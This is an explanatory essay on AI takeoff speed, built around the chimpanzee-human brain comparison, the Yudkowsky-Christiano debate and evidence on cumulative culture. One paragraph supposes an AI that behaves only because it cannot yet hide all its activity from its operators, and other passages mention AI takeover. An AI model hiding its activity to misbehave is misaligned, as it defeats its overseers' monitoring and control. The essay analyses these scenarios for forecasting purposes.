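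A large training run may take several hundred thousand steps, about the number of generations since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, but it takes months instead of millions of years. Adjusting a trillion weights in one step doesn't add a trillion bits of useful knowledge, because the examples in a batch contain limited information and many of the adjustments overlap or cancel.

Training a network also resembles one animal's learning more than evolution. A child's brain adjusts a vast number of synapses in response to experience, within a structure set by its genes. In AI, the network's architecture and training method correspond to that structure. Researchers improve these largely by trying variations and keeping the ones that work, which is closer to selection, but they can test an idea in days and deliberately combine the best features of two designs. We therefore can't predict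 from gradient descent alone how quickly anyone will find a better design.

### Kurzweil's comparison

Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* that evolution added "roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years", while the price-performance of computing doubles "about every sixteen months". Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys.

A cubic inch is about 16 ml, so at that pace a chimpanzee-sized brain would reach human size in about 5.6 million years. That is a fair average, although there were long periods without growth. But Kurzweil describes brain growth as a fixed addition and computer growth as a doubling, so the two are hard to compare. On Gingerich's figures, brain size doubled every 1.7 million years, so computing per dollar has doubled about 1.2 million times faster.

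The sixteen-month doubling time is open to question. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) reported that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but sixteen months is longer than a year, so by his figures the acceleration has stopped. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that the arithmetic a dollar buys doubles more slowly, about every two and a half years.

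Training compute, the total FLOP used to train one model, has grown much faster than either figure. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, it doubles every five and a half months, more than three million times faster than the brain did.

Most of that growth came from using more chips for longer. A doubling every two and a half years is only 1.32-fold growth per year, which leaves another factor of 3.4 per year. If all of that came from higher spending, a training run that cost $1 billion would be followed five years later by one that cost about $450 billion. Companies can't keep that up for long, so the present rate is a poor guide to growth in the more distant future.

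### A model three times larger

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for Open Philanthropy, used the growth of training compute to turn the chimpanzee–human comparison into a number of years. His example from 2023 has these steps:

1. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, so the AI equivalent is a model three times larger.
2. A larger model needs more training data. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, data should grow in proportion to size, so it also triples.
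3. Training compute is proportional to size times data, so it grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, or roughly tenfold.

At 4.5-fold growth per year, the wait for ten times the compute is

log(10) ÷ log(4.5) ≈ 1.5 years.

The AI industry would take 18 months to achieve an increase that took our ancestors about six million years. Davidson gave this as one reason AI might go quickly from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

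His best guess, however, was that closing that gap would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that also counts better algorithms. This would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. He gave even odds that the whole transition would take less than three years.

The example assumes that brain size was what limited human ancestors' abilities. If they also needed better wiring, adding more chips wouldn't provide the equivalent for AI. They may also have needed language and teaching, but AI systems already learn from what people have written. The example also treats chimpanzees as representative of what a smaller brain can do, although evolution never selected them for economic tasks.

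It also assumes that brain volume and training compute measure the same thing, but volume corresponds more closely to the size of a model. The nearest equivalent of training compute is the amount of processing a brain does while it learns, which depends on its size and the length of childhood. Davidson notes that humans learn for only one to two times as long as chimpanzees do. By that measure, the increase from chimpanzee to human was three- to sixfold, which AI would match in about 9 to 14 months. A model that gets three times the data as well as three times the size might therefore gain more than our ancestors did.

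Davidson found some support in people alive today. A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and if the pattern held, a brain three times as large would go with about 60 extra points. But people with larger brains may differ in other ways that raise their scores, and nobody has a brain three times the average size. He also acknowledged that both comparisons place intelligence on a single scale, whereas AI can be far ahead of people at one task and far behind at another.

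The recent history of AI is a further reason for caution. Training compute for the leading models grew 4.5-fold per year between 2010 and 2024, which amounts to about nine tenfold increases. If each of these was equivalent to the step from ape to human, that step can't always have the effects it had in human evolution.

### What the search cost

Davidson's example counts the computation needed to run and train the larger brain, but not the computation that went into evolving a brain worth enlarging. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the latter in 2020 as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the world. Cotra put the combined processing of all animal nervous systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, most of it in tiny creatures such as worms. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since nervous systems appeared, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

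The largest training runs of 2025 used somewhat less than 10²⁷ FLOP, over a hundred trillion times less than the estimate for evolution. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure Carlsmith favours, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, far less than those training runs used.

Repeating only the part of the search that separates us from chimpanzees would take much less computation. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they would have performed about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP over six million years. That is a very rough figure, but it is more than ten million times the size of a 2025 training run, whereas Davidson's example involves only a tenfold increase. His figure is so much smaller because it covers only the result of the search. Someone who already has a design that improves with size doesn't have to repeat the search.

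Engineers might also search far more efficiently than evolution. Nearly all of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP went to finding food and avoiding predators, in animals whose descendants never became intelligent. On the other hand, animals evolved in the real world, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a deeper problem in a 2012 paper on what evolution can tell us about the difficulty of AI. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it happened on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Evolution may have needed a great deal of luck as well as 10⁴¹ FLOP, in which case a similar search by computer would probably fail.

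Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this effect distorts less, such as abilities that evolved separately in animals outside our line. Crows and octopuses solve problems with brains very different from ours, which suggests that such abilities can evolve without extraordinary luck. Similarly, Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, including the Neanderthals, so the growth was probably not a fluke. Only one of those lineages went on to build cities and computers, and we can't tell from a single case how likely that was.

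## Does the step from chimpanzee to human predict sudden gains in AI?

Human brains tripled in size, and humans came to dominate the planet. Using that to forecast AI requires working out how much ability each improvement to the brain added, and explaining why improvements to AI should add ability at a similar rate. Yudkowsky made a careful attempt in his 2013 paper, where he asked whether returns shrink as a mind grows. If each equal gain in ability took ten times the resources of the last, an AI that used its intelligence to improve itself would soon stall, an outcome he calls an "intelligence fizzle".

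### What the growth of the brain implies

The brain uses 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go to other things, such as the immune system. Yudkowsky argues that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much to reproductive success wherever the body uses it. If it added far more in the immune system, animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more offspring until the difference disappeared.

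Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. An animal that already outwits the deer it hunts may gain nothing from thinking harder, in which case its descendants will have smaller brains and use the saved energy elsewhere. But if thinking harder would still help, brains will grow, because brain tissue now provides more benefit for the energy it uses. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can increase total spending on lighting because people get more light for their money.

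Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominid brains that improvements in the brain's "software", the way its neurons process information, must have raised the return on extra brain tissue. Extra tissue must also have kept improving thinking, and better thinking must have kept leading to more offspring.

A small model helps to show how far this reasoning goes. Let s be the size of the brain, A the quality of its software and c the cost of feeding each unit of it. Suppose the benefit to the animal is As^a, where a is between 0 and 1 and is higher if returns shrink more slowly. The net benefit, As^a − cs, is greatest when

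s = (aA/c)^(1/(1−a)).

If a is 0.5, doubling the quality of the software makes the best brain size four times as large, which is the ratio Yudkowsky gives for humans and chimpanzees (skull measurements suggest a ratio closer to three). If a is 0.9, a 15% improvement in software is enough for the same fourfold increase, and if a is 0.1, the software has to become about three and a half times as good. Nobody knows the real value of a. Yudkowsky accepts that we can infer very little about the size of the returns from the growth of the brain, only that they did not shrink sharply.

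The formula also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Halving c has the same effect as doubling A, so brains could have grown because cooking or better hunting made energy easier to get, with no change in software. But easier access to energy would have helped other organs too. It explains the brain's large share of the body's energy only if extra energy did more good in the brain than elsewhere, which is part of what he was trying to show.

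He thinks selection would have enlarged the brain much sooner if size were enough, and he has other reasons for not inferring intelligence directly from brain size. Among people alive today, brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or illness may affect both. John von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice the average person's, but his brain does not seem to have been even twice the average size. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent, so a brain of that size can't automatically produce superintelligence.

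It is also unclear why human brains stopped growing. Difficulty in childbirth may have limited head size, but some people have unusually large heads, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Perhaps more brain tissue no longer added much ability, or the added ability no longer led people to have more children.

Yudkowsky does claim that the returns on larger brains and further evolution can have been only so bad. Our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times the size of an *Australopithecus* brain, or ever longer periods of evolution, to become human. About 2.3 million years separate the earliest *Australopithecus afarensis* from the *Homo erectus* of Java, and about 1.6 million separate the latter from us. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, so similar intervals need not represent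 similar amounts of selection. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with a rule that each step takes ten times as much as the last. This is one reason he expected that an AI could make large gains on existing computers.

Better hardware and better software can also make each other more valuable. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1% is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, an improved algorithm is worth more to an AI that runs on more chips. Yudkowsky thought that adding chips alone might push an AI past the point where it improves itself without limit, but saw little way to estimate how likely that was. For the same reason, he thought it pointless to predict the arrival of AI from a graph of computing power.

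### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in the forest, and being good at science would have helped little with that. The skills needed for survival and for science overlap somewhat, or humans would never have evolved. But simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, and those changes would not have spread if they didn't also help chimpanzees survive and reproduce. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the central passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

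Selection also does not act on future benefits. Knowledge that builds up over generations is very valuable to a population, but an individual benefits little from passing on a skill. When conditions change, a skill that once made no difference to survival can begin to affect it, and may then improve very quickly. Christiano argues that, in general, evolution smoothly improves whatever it is selecting for at the time and can produce sudden changes in anything else.

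AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, testing each system on work that people want done and keeping the changes that help. An AI comparable to a chimpanzee would already have gone through years of this selection and would be worth a great deal of money. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly argues that if someone had selected for human-like success, it should have been possible to get an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable.

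Christiano still expects change to be fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy was growing at 3–4% when he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021.

He also pointed out a limit on how strong the human case can be as evidence. Let p be the probability that evolution would produce a jump like ours even if intelligence itself improves smoothly. The jump can be at most 1/p times as likely if intelligence comes in leaps as it is if intelligence improves smoothly. Someone who initially gives leaps a 20% chance should therefore raise that to at most 33% if p is one half, or 71% if p is one tenth, after learning about humans and chimpanzees. The disagreement is largely about p, and Christiano thinks his explanation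 was quite likely from the start. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away inconvenient evidence often have low prior probabilities.

### One history on two graphs

Christiano's argument amounts to changing where a graph begins. A graph covering the whole history of animals with brains would span more than 500 million years. It would plot how good the most capable animal was at making tools, doing science and building on what others know. The line would stay near the bottom until the last few million years, when our own ancestors appear, and then rise steeply. Anyone who expects AI to develop in the same way should expect a long period of weak systems and then a very sudden rise.

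The second graph starts when selection for those abilities began. If that was two million years ago, the last two millimetres of the first graph fill the whole page, and the line climbs gradually across it. Developers have selected AI for usefulness from the beginning, so on Christiano's view AI's history should look like the second graph, though over years instead of millions of years.

Nobody knows, however, when selection for those abilities became strong. If someone picks the date by looking for the point where ability started to rise, the second graph is bound to look smooth, so its smoothness isn't evidence of anything. Stone tools provide an independent clue, because our ancestors were making them well before their brains grew much. If making better tools already helped them survive, the second graph should begin earlier, with a long flat stretch. But brain size is only a rough guide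 to ability, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

The shape also depends on what the height measures. If the height measures power over the world, even the second graph stays almost flat until farming begins, about 12,000 years ago. On a page 20 centimetres wide, everything since then takes up just over a millimetre. Brains did not grow during that time, so something else, such as the accumulation of culture, must have caused this last rise.

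*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, argues that the human case still provides some evidence, though weak, for sudden progress. Evolution can take only small steps, so a rapid change in ability suggests that the space of possible minds contains "cliffs", where a small change in design makes a large difference in ability. A search that aims directly at intelligence should find these cliffs more easily than one that aims at something else. But the step from ape to human took about 240,000 generations, so the cliff may have been a long, steep slope. A reader of the post replied that evolution had been moving in other directions until recently, so its later speed provides little evidence about AI either way.

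### A few genes and many domains

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not been selecting for science, but pointed out that this was as true of early humans as of chimpanzees. Selection favoured humans who were good at chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting one another. The resulting brains could also do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics.

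Relatively few genetic changes separate humans from an ape whose genes had spread because they were useful to apes. Yudkowsky argued that if so few changes gave humans access to so many subjects at once, then designs must exist in which "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". In his view, such designs exist even though evolution was not aiming for them. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by reasoning that progress might be smooth because the circumstances were different this time, and that smooth progress should therefore be the default.

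The chimpanzee–human comparison is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the human case entirely, because it shows that a general ability can come from a modest change to a less general brain. It doesn't show how suddenly the ability arrived, because the changes were spread over hundreds of thousands of generations and each may have added something. If AI developers found equivalent changes one at a time, they might see a series of moderate gains. They would see a single large jump only if several changes were useless until all were in place, or if one change produced most of the gain.

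Yudkowsky also conceded that, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved under selection for generality, people who aim for generality should expect a somewhat different curve. AI training already seemed to follow a different path. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could handle many writing tasks but lacked a chimpanzee's depth of understanding. He thought it very plausible that AI would first become general in systems much simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason why the next stage should take years, especially if a company got excited by the result and ran the system on a hundred times as many chips.

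### Whether a near-complete system has near-complete effects

Christiano's forecast assumes that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would have only slightly smaller effects. In their exchange, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about this more than about anything in biology. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but less than 10% of the impact, and asked where he could find the chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon.

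Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 0.6% of such jobs. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Small, steady improvements in accuracy therefore produce an abrupt change in what the system can do alone. But if a person can repair each mistake, the 95% system still does about 95 of the 100 steps correctly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* mentions this as a reason to expect AI's economic value to rise smoothly, since people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks, while a wild animal has to manage everything itself. Finding the mistakes takes time, so human help recovers only part of the value.

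Yudkowsky's examples from business are less convincing. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency had nearly all the ideas behind Bitcoin and a tenth of its transactions. One of several similar products often wins most of the market. The examples therefore show how unequally firms succeed, but Christiano's claim is about what people can do with the technology, and people could also buy books online from shops other than Amazon.

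His better example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. It added little to existing AI methods, by his account, yet it broke the trend in Go ability. Christiano thought that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expected AI that can transform the world to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, where somebody has usually tried the easy improvements.

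Yudkowsky answered that even in a large industry, very few people may be working on the approach that turns out to be crucial. The Wright brothers' spending was a tiny part of all investment in vehicles, and DeepMind's small team worked on Go while other companies were putting billions into software. He argued that the first AI capable of taking over the world might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano replied that earlier versions of the prototype should still have been able to do nearly the same thing. If an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, there should have been one years earlier that could do it in a month, and that one would have reached superintelligence first.

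A small gain in ability can change an AI's behaviour completely if it crosses a threshold set by the AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. If it became able to hide everything, it might misbehave. Christiano's economic measures would give little warning of such a change.

### Could developers overlook something simple?

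Ngo had examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* in 2020. He asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He gave a 50% chance that the answer to the first question is yes, and 30% for the second. If Christiano's argument needs both answers to be yes, and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of working. Its failure would remove a reason for ignoring the chimpanzee–human comparison, but would not establish that AI will gain abilities suddenly. Ngo said that his own view had shifted only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

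Ngo considered three reasons why no other species has anything like human culture. He gave a 45% chance that the main reason is a lack of direct selection for cultural skills, as Christiano suggests. Language is useless to an animal with nobody to talk to, and a listener may be lied to. But other kinds of cooperation have overcome similar problems by starting among relatives, so it is odd that language did not start that way in many species.

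He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use until an animal has good general and social skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, the skill passes along a chain of about 1/(1 − q) learners before someone gets it wrong. Raising q from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% lengthens the chain to 100. The value of culture could therefore rise abruptly as copying improved, even under constant selection. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before the others are in place. Both explanations would make sudden gains in AI more likely.

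The question about animals only partly separates the two sides. Christiano's argument depends on there being simple, powerful changes that evolution had no reason to favour. Yudkowsky's also depends on such changes, because AI developers might find one by chance. They disagree about whether developers will find these changes early, while AI is weak and the gain is small, or late.

Ngo doubted that developers would always find them early. For example, much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. He also doubted that an observer who had never seen culture would have predicted that chimpanzees could gain so much from it. AI researchers can learn from the human example, but they understand little about how human intelligence works.

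A late discovery could have a larger effect because computing keeps getting cheaper. If insights only save computing power, steady growth in computing will smooth out their irregular arrival. But if an insight multiplies what each chip can achieve, one that would have made a modest difference on a small computer will make a large difference after years of growth in hardware. Ngo thought AI was moving towards the second situation, because researchers were increasingly using general methods that improve with scale instead of building in their own knowledge of each task.

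Developers may also fail to select for what they want. Skill at science is hard to score, so they train a system on something easier to measure and hope that other skills follow. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict text, and its other abilities were by-products. Progress could then be smooth on the measured task and sudden on the abilities that matter, as Christiano says happened in evolution. He replies that this happens within individual training runs but not across the field as a whole, since companies compare finished systems by their usefulness and drop the ones that disappoint. Ngo found that plausible for the past but expected the problem to grow as AI systems became more general. Overall, he found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

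### The problem of a single case

Both sides are trying to learn about intelligence in general from one event. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that all the most impressive gains come from a single species. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in several ways that could each explain some of our success. There are far more of us, we communicate much better, and we can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Yudkowsky compared the problem to working out how much of an investment portfolio's 20% return came from stocks and how much from bonds. The more of our power comes from population and writing, the less can have come from better brains.

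Some of the gains may have been available only once. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable, so greater generality would add nothing. If that were true, AI might reach the human threshold suddenly, but there would be no similar threshold above it. We can't tell from the single step from chimpanzee to human whether there are other thresholds.

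The step from chimpanzee to human is a single case, and one way to deal with that is to look at other technologies. AI Impacts measures a sudden advance by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Advances worth more than ten years seemed to be rare on measures that people cared about, and the group had verified about five at the time of writing. It was not convinced by any of the arguments for expecting AI to be an exception, including the one from chimpanzees, but it called the question open.

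That low rate is relevant only if AI resembles the other technologies. Ngo thinks it would be fairer to compare AI with fields that, like those using DNA sequencing, depend directly on a resource whose price is falling exponentially. Yudkowsky compares AI to the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, where nothing much happened until the machine worked. But he picked those examples because they were sudden, so they show that such inventions occur, not how often.

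Ngo suggests a few more cases from evolution, including the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared in the fossil record. He also considers invasive species and the runaway evolution of ornaments such as a peacock's tail, but attributes both to a change in what selection was favouring. If such changes explain most of evolution's jumps, Christiano's account of the human jump becomes more likely, but nobody seems to have counted how many they explain.

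### What each side predicted

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprising events without having predicted them. The table lists the main checkable forecasts from their exchange.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Will world output double in four years before it first doubles in one? | Yes | No; output stays near its trend until AI ends the world |
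| Will world output grow 10% in a year before then? | Very likely | Hard to see happening, but not impossible |
| How will AI coding tools develop? | A weak start, then steady improvement, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and perhaps doubling annually | Neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would be very surprising |
| How much money will have gone into the technology that leads to transformative AI? | Trillions of dollars | Possibly very little, if it is a prototype outside the mainstream |

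Christiano's forecasts are easier to test than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction is that AI will suddenly become able to generalise very widely, and he expects the world to end soon afterwards, which would leave little time to test the prediction. Christiano asked whether graphs of AI performance against model size would at least look different when AI gained this ability. Yudkowsky said they might not, since the new system could begin by doing well on tasks that few people were measuring.

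Christiano and Yudkowsky found one concrete disagreement, over the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted in February 2022, records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded the bet.

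Yudkowsky had thought the result twice as likely as Christiano did, so he earned one "bit" of credit under Christiano's scoring. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought that outcome more likely than a win. Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on steady scaling.

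Christiano did not think the bet tested the deeper disagreement, though. Few people had invested in AI for proving theorems, so there was hardly any trend to break, and his view that progress is smooth applies to crowded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025.

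## How much of the human advantage comes from culture

The chimpanzee argument attributes human power to changes in the brain. Many anthropologists think people outdo chimpanzees mainly because of cumulative culture, the knowledge that people inherit and add to. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes this as a ratchet, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out until people can do things that none could have invented alone.

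Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and reasoning about causes, but they doubt that this explains how people came to live almost everywhere on land. To survive a winter, the Inuit of central Arctic Canada needed layered caribou-skin clothing, snow houses, stone lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons with detachable heads. Boyd and colleagues don't think anyone stranded there could work out how to make all this in time to survive.

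Relying on one's own judgement can be harmful. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it edible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste still cause serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would slowly poison the family.

### Children and apes on the same tests

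If larger brains make people better at thinking in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of problem, but if the human advantage begins with learning from others, they should pull ahead on social problems first. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The full set took each participant three to five hours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

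| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Locating a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but the children did far better on the social ones. Much of that lead came from one task, learning by watching, which made up a third of the social score although each participant had only three tries at it. Without that task, the children's lead on the social tasks falls from 38 points to 20.

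Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture. They also mention that the human speciality may instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better than the apes at working out hidden physical causes, such as what made a noise.

The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had scores largely comparable to those of apes, which have much bigger brains. If the tests can barely distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, they may also miss real differences between a chimpanzee and a child. In the comparison with children, the chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of development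 ahead of them. That comparison therefore can't show how much of an adult's ability comes from culture and how much from brain development.

The social gap may also be narrower than these scores suggest. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, later studies found that chimpanzees look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object is, as if expecting the person to search there.

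### Copying what nobody could invent

Cumulative culture requires individuals to learn things from others that they could not have discovered alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 found that some other animals can do this too, though some researchers had thought only humans could.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a box of peanuts in each of two enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia, where 66 chimpanzees lived. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, drop in the ball and let the drawer close. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, and keepers found no balls in the boxes during another eight. The researchers then spent eight days training one female from each group. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees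 learned the trick, all after watching it work at least nine times. A chimpanzee called Rachel needed only nine demonstrations, while another, Renate, watched 406 and never succeeded.

In Bridges, Royka and colleagues' *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), bees had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to open a box and reach sugar water. No untrained colony opened the box, even with access on 24 consecutive days. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for moving the blue tab. Five of the 15 bees that then foraged beside a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

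If bumblebees can do this, it doesn't take a large brain and can't be what sets humans apart. However, both experiments show only that no animal invented the skill in the time available, not that inventing it was impossible. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether their chimpanzees copied the sequence of actions or only learned which objects mattered. Human culture is cumulative because improvements build on earlier ones, and neither experiment showed that happening.

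Wild chimpanzees learn a great deal from one another. The Max Planck Society's *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture* reports a 2026 study that found nearly 70 apparently learned behaviours in one community. The anthropologist Andrea Migliano told Scientific American that rigid hierarchies, limited movement between groups and the lack of spoken language restrict how much knowledge chimpanzees can accumulate. If so, a small improvement in communication could have had large effects without making any individual much better at solving problems alone.

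### Skills that isolated groups lost

If culture matters as much as these anthropologists believe, people with ordinary human brains should struggle when they lack the right knowledge. Boyd and colleagues give the example of John Franklin's British expedition, which ice trapped at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, but Franklin's men never learned to live off the land, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island starting in 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his whole crew.

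The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin had well over 100 men to feed and Amundsen had six. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's crew. But differences in intelligence don't easily explain the different outcomes.

By the 1850s the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland had lost the kayaks, bows and fishing spears that their ancestors had used, although caribou and fish were plentiful. They remembered that such tools had existed but could not recreate them. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how. One of these migrants, quoted in *Introducing the North Water*, recalled, "We taught them to shoot with bow and arrows." The population, which had been shrinking, then began to grow.

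Boyd and colleagues attribute the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make the tools. But *Introducing the North Water* says the tools were already missing when outsiders met the group in 1817. The epidemic therefore can't have been the original cause, and the group went without the tools for at least 45 years.

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes a larger and more disputed case. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. One Tasmanian site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared.

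Henrich explains this with a mathematical model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but luck and experiment make some copies better than others, with a spread of β. If there are N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who outdoes the teacher, and everyone can copy that person next. If α is five times β, skill improves in groups of more than about 83 learners and declines in smaller ones. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α seven times β, the group needs about 620 learners. A shrinking group can therefore keep simple skills while losing difficult ones. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* applies the model with a ratio of five and finds that human foragers meet enough people in a lifetime for skills to improve, but chimpanzees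 don't meet enough other chimpanzees.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools among 40 farming and herding societies. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review that found no general decline in Tasmania, where people still made canoes, clothes and complex stone tools. The paper also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four made by earlier participants. The planes improved over the generations only when people saw a single plane, perhaps because the others had too much to remember.

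These doubts concern the effect of population size. They don't explain how the Polar Inuit could have rebuilt the kayak by intelligence alone.

### Modern brains long before modern power

Large brains may have been necessary for building cities and spacecraft, but they clearly weren't enough. Some people had brains as large as ours at least 200,000 years ago, and for more than nine-tenths of the time since then, people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and modern science only a few centuries ago.

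Brain wiring matters as well as brain size, so a later improvement in wiring could explain the human advantage. *The Acheulean handaxe* considers this as an explanation for why technology began to change faster after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Another improvement about 100,000 years ago might explain the signs of modern behaviour at several African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago. But those signs vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and reappeared later. A useful genetic change is unlikely to vanish and return, whereas small groups can lose a skill and later groups can reinvent it.

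Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a feedback in which more people make more inventions, and those inventions support a larger population. Progress could therefore accelerate for thousands of years with no change in the brain.

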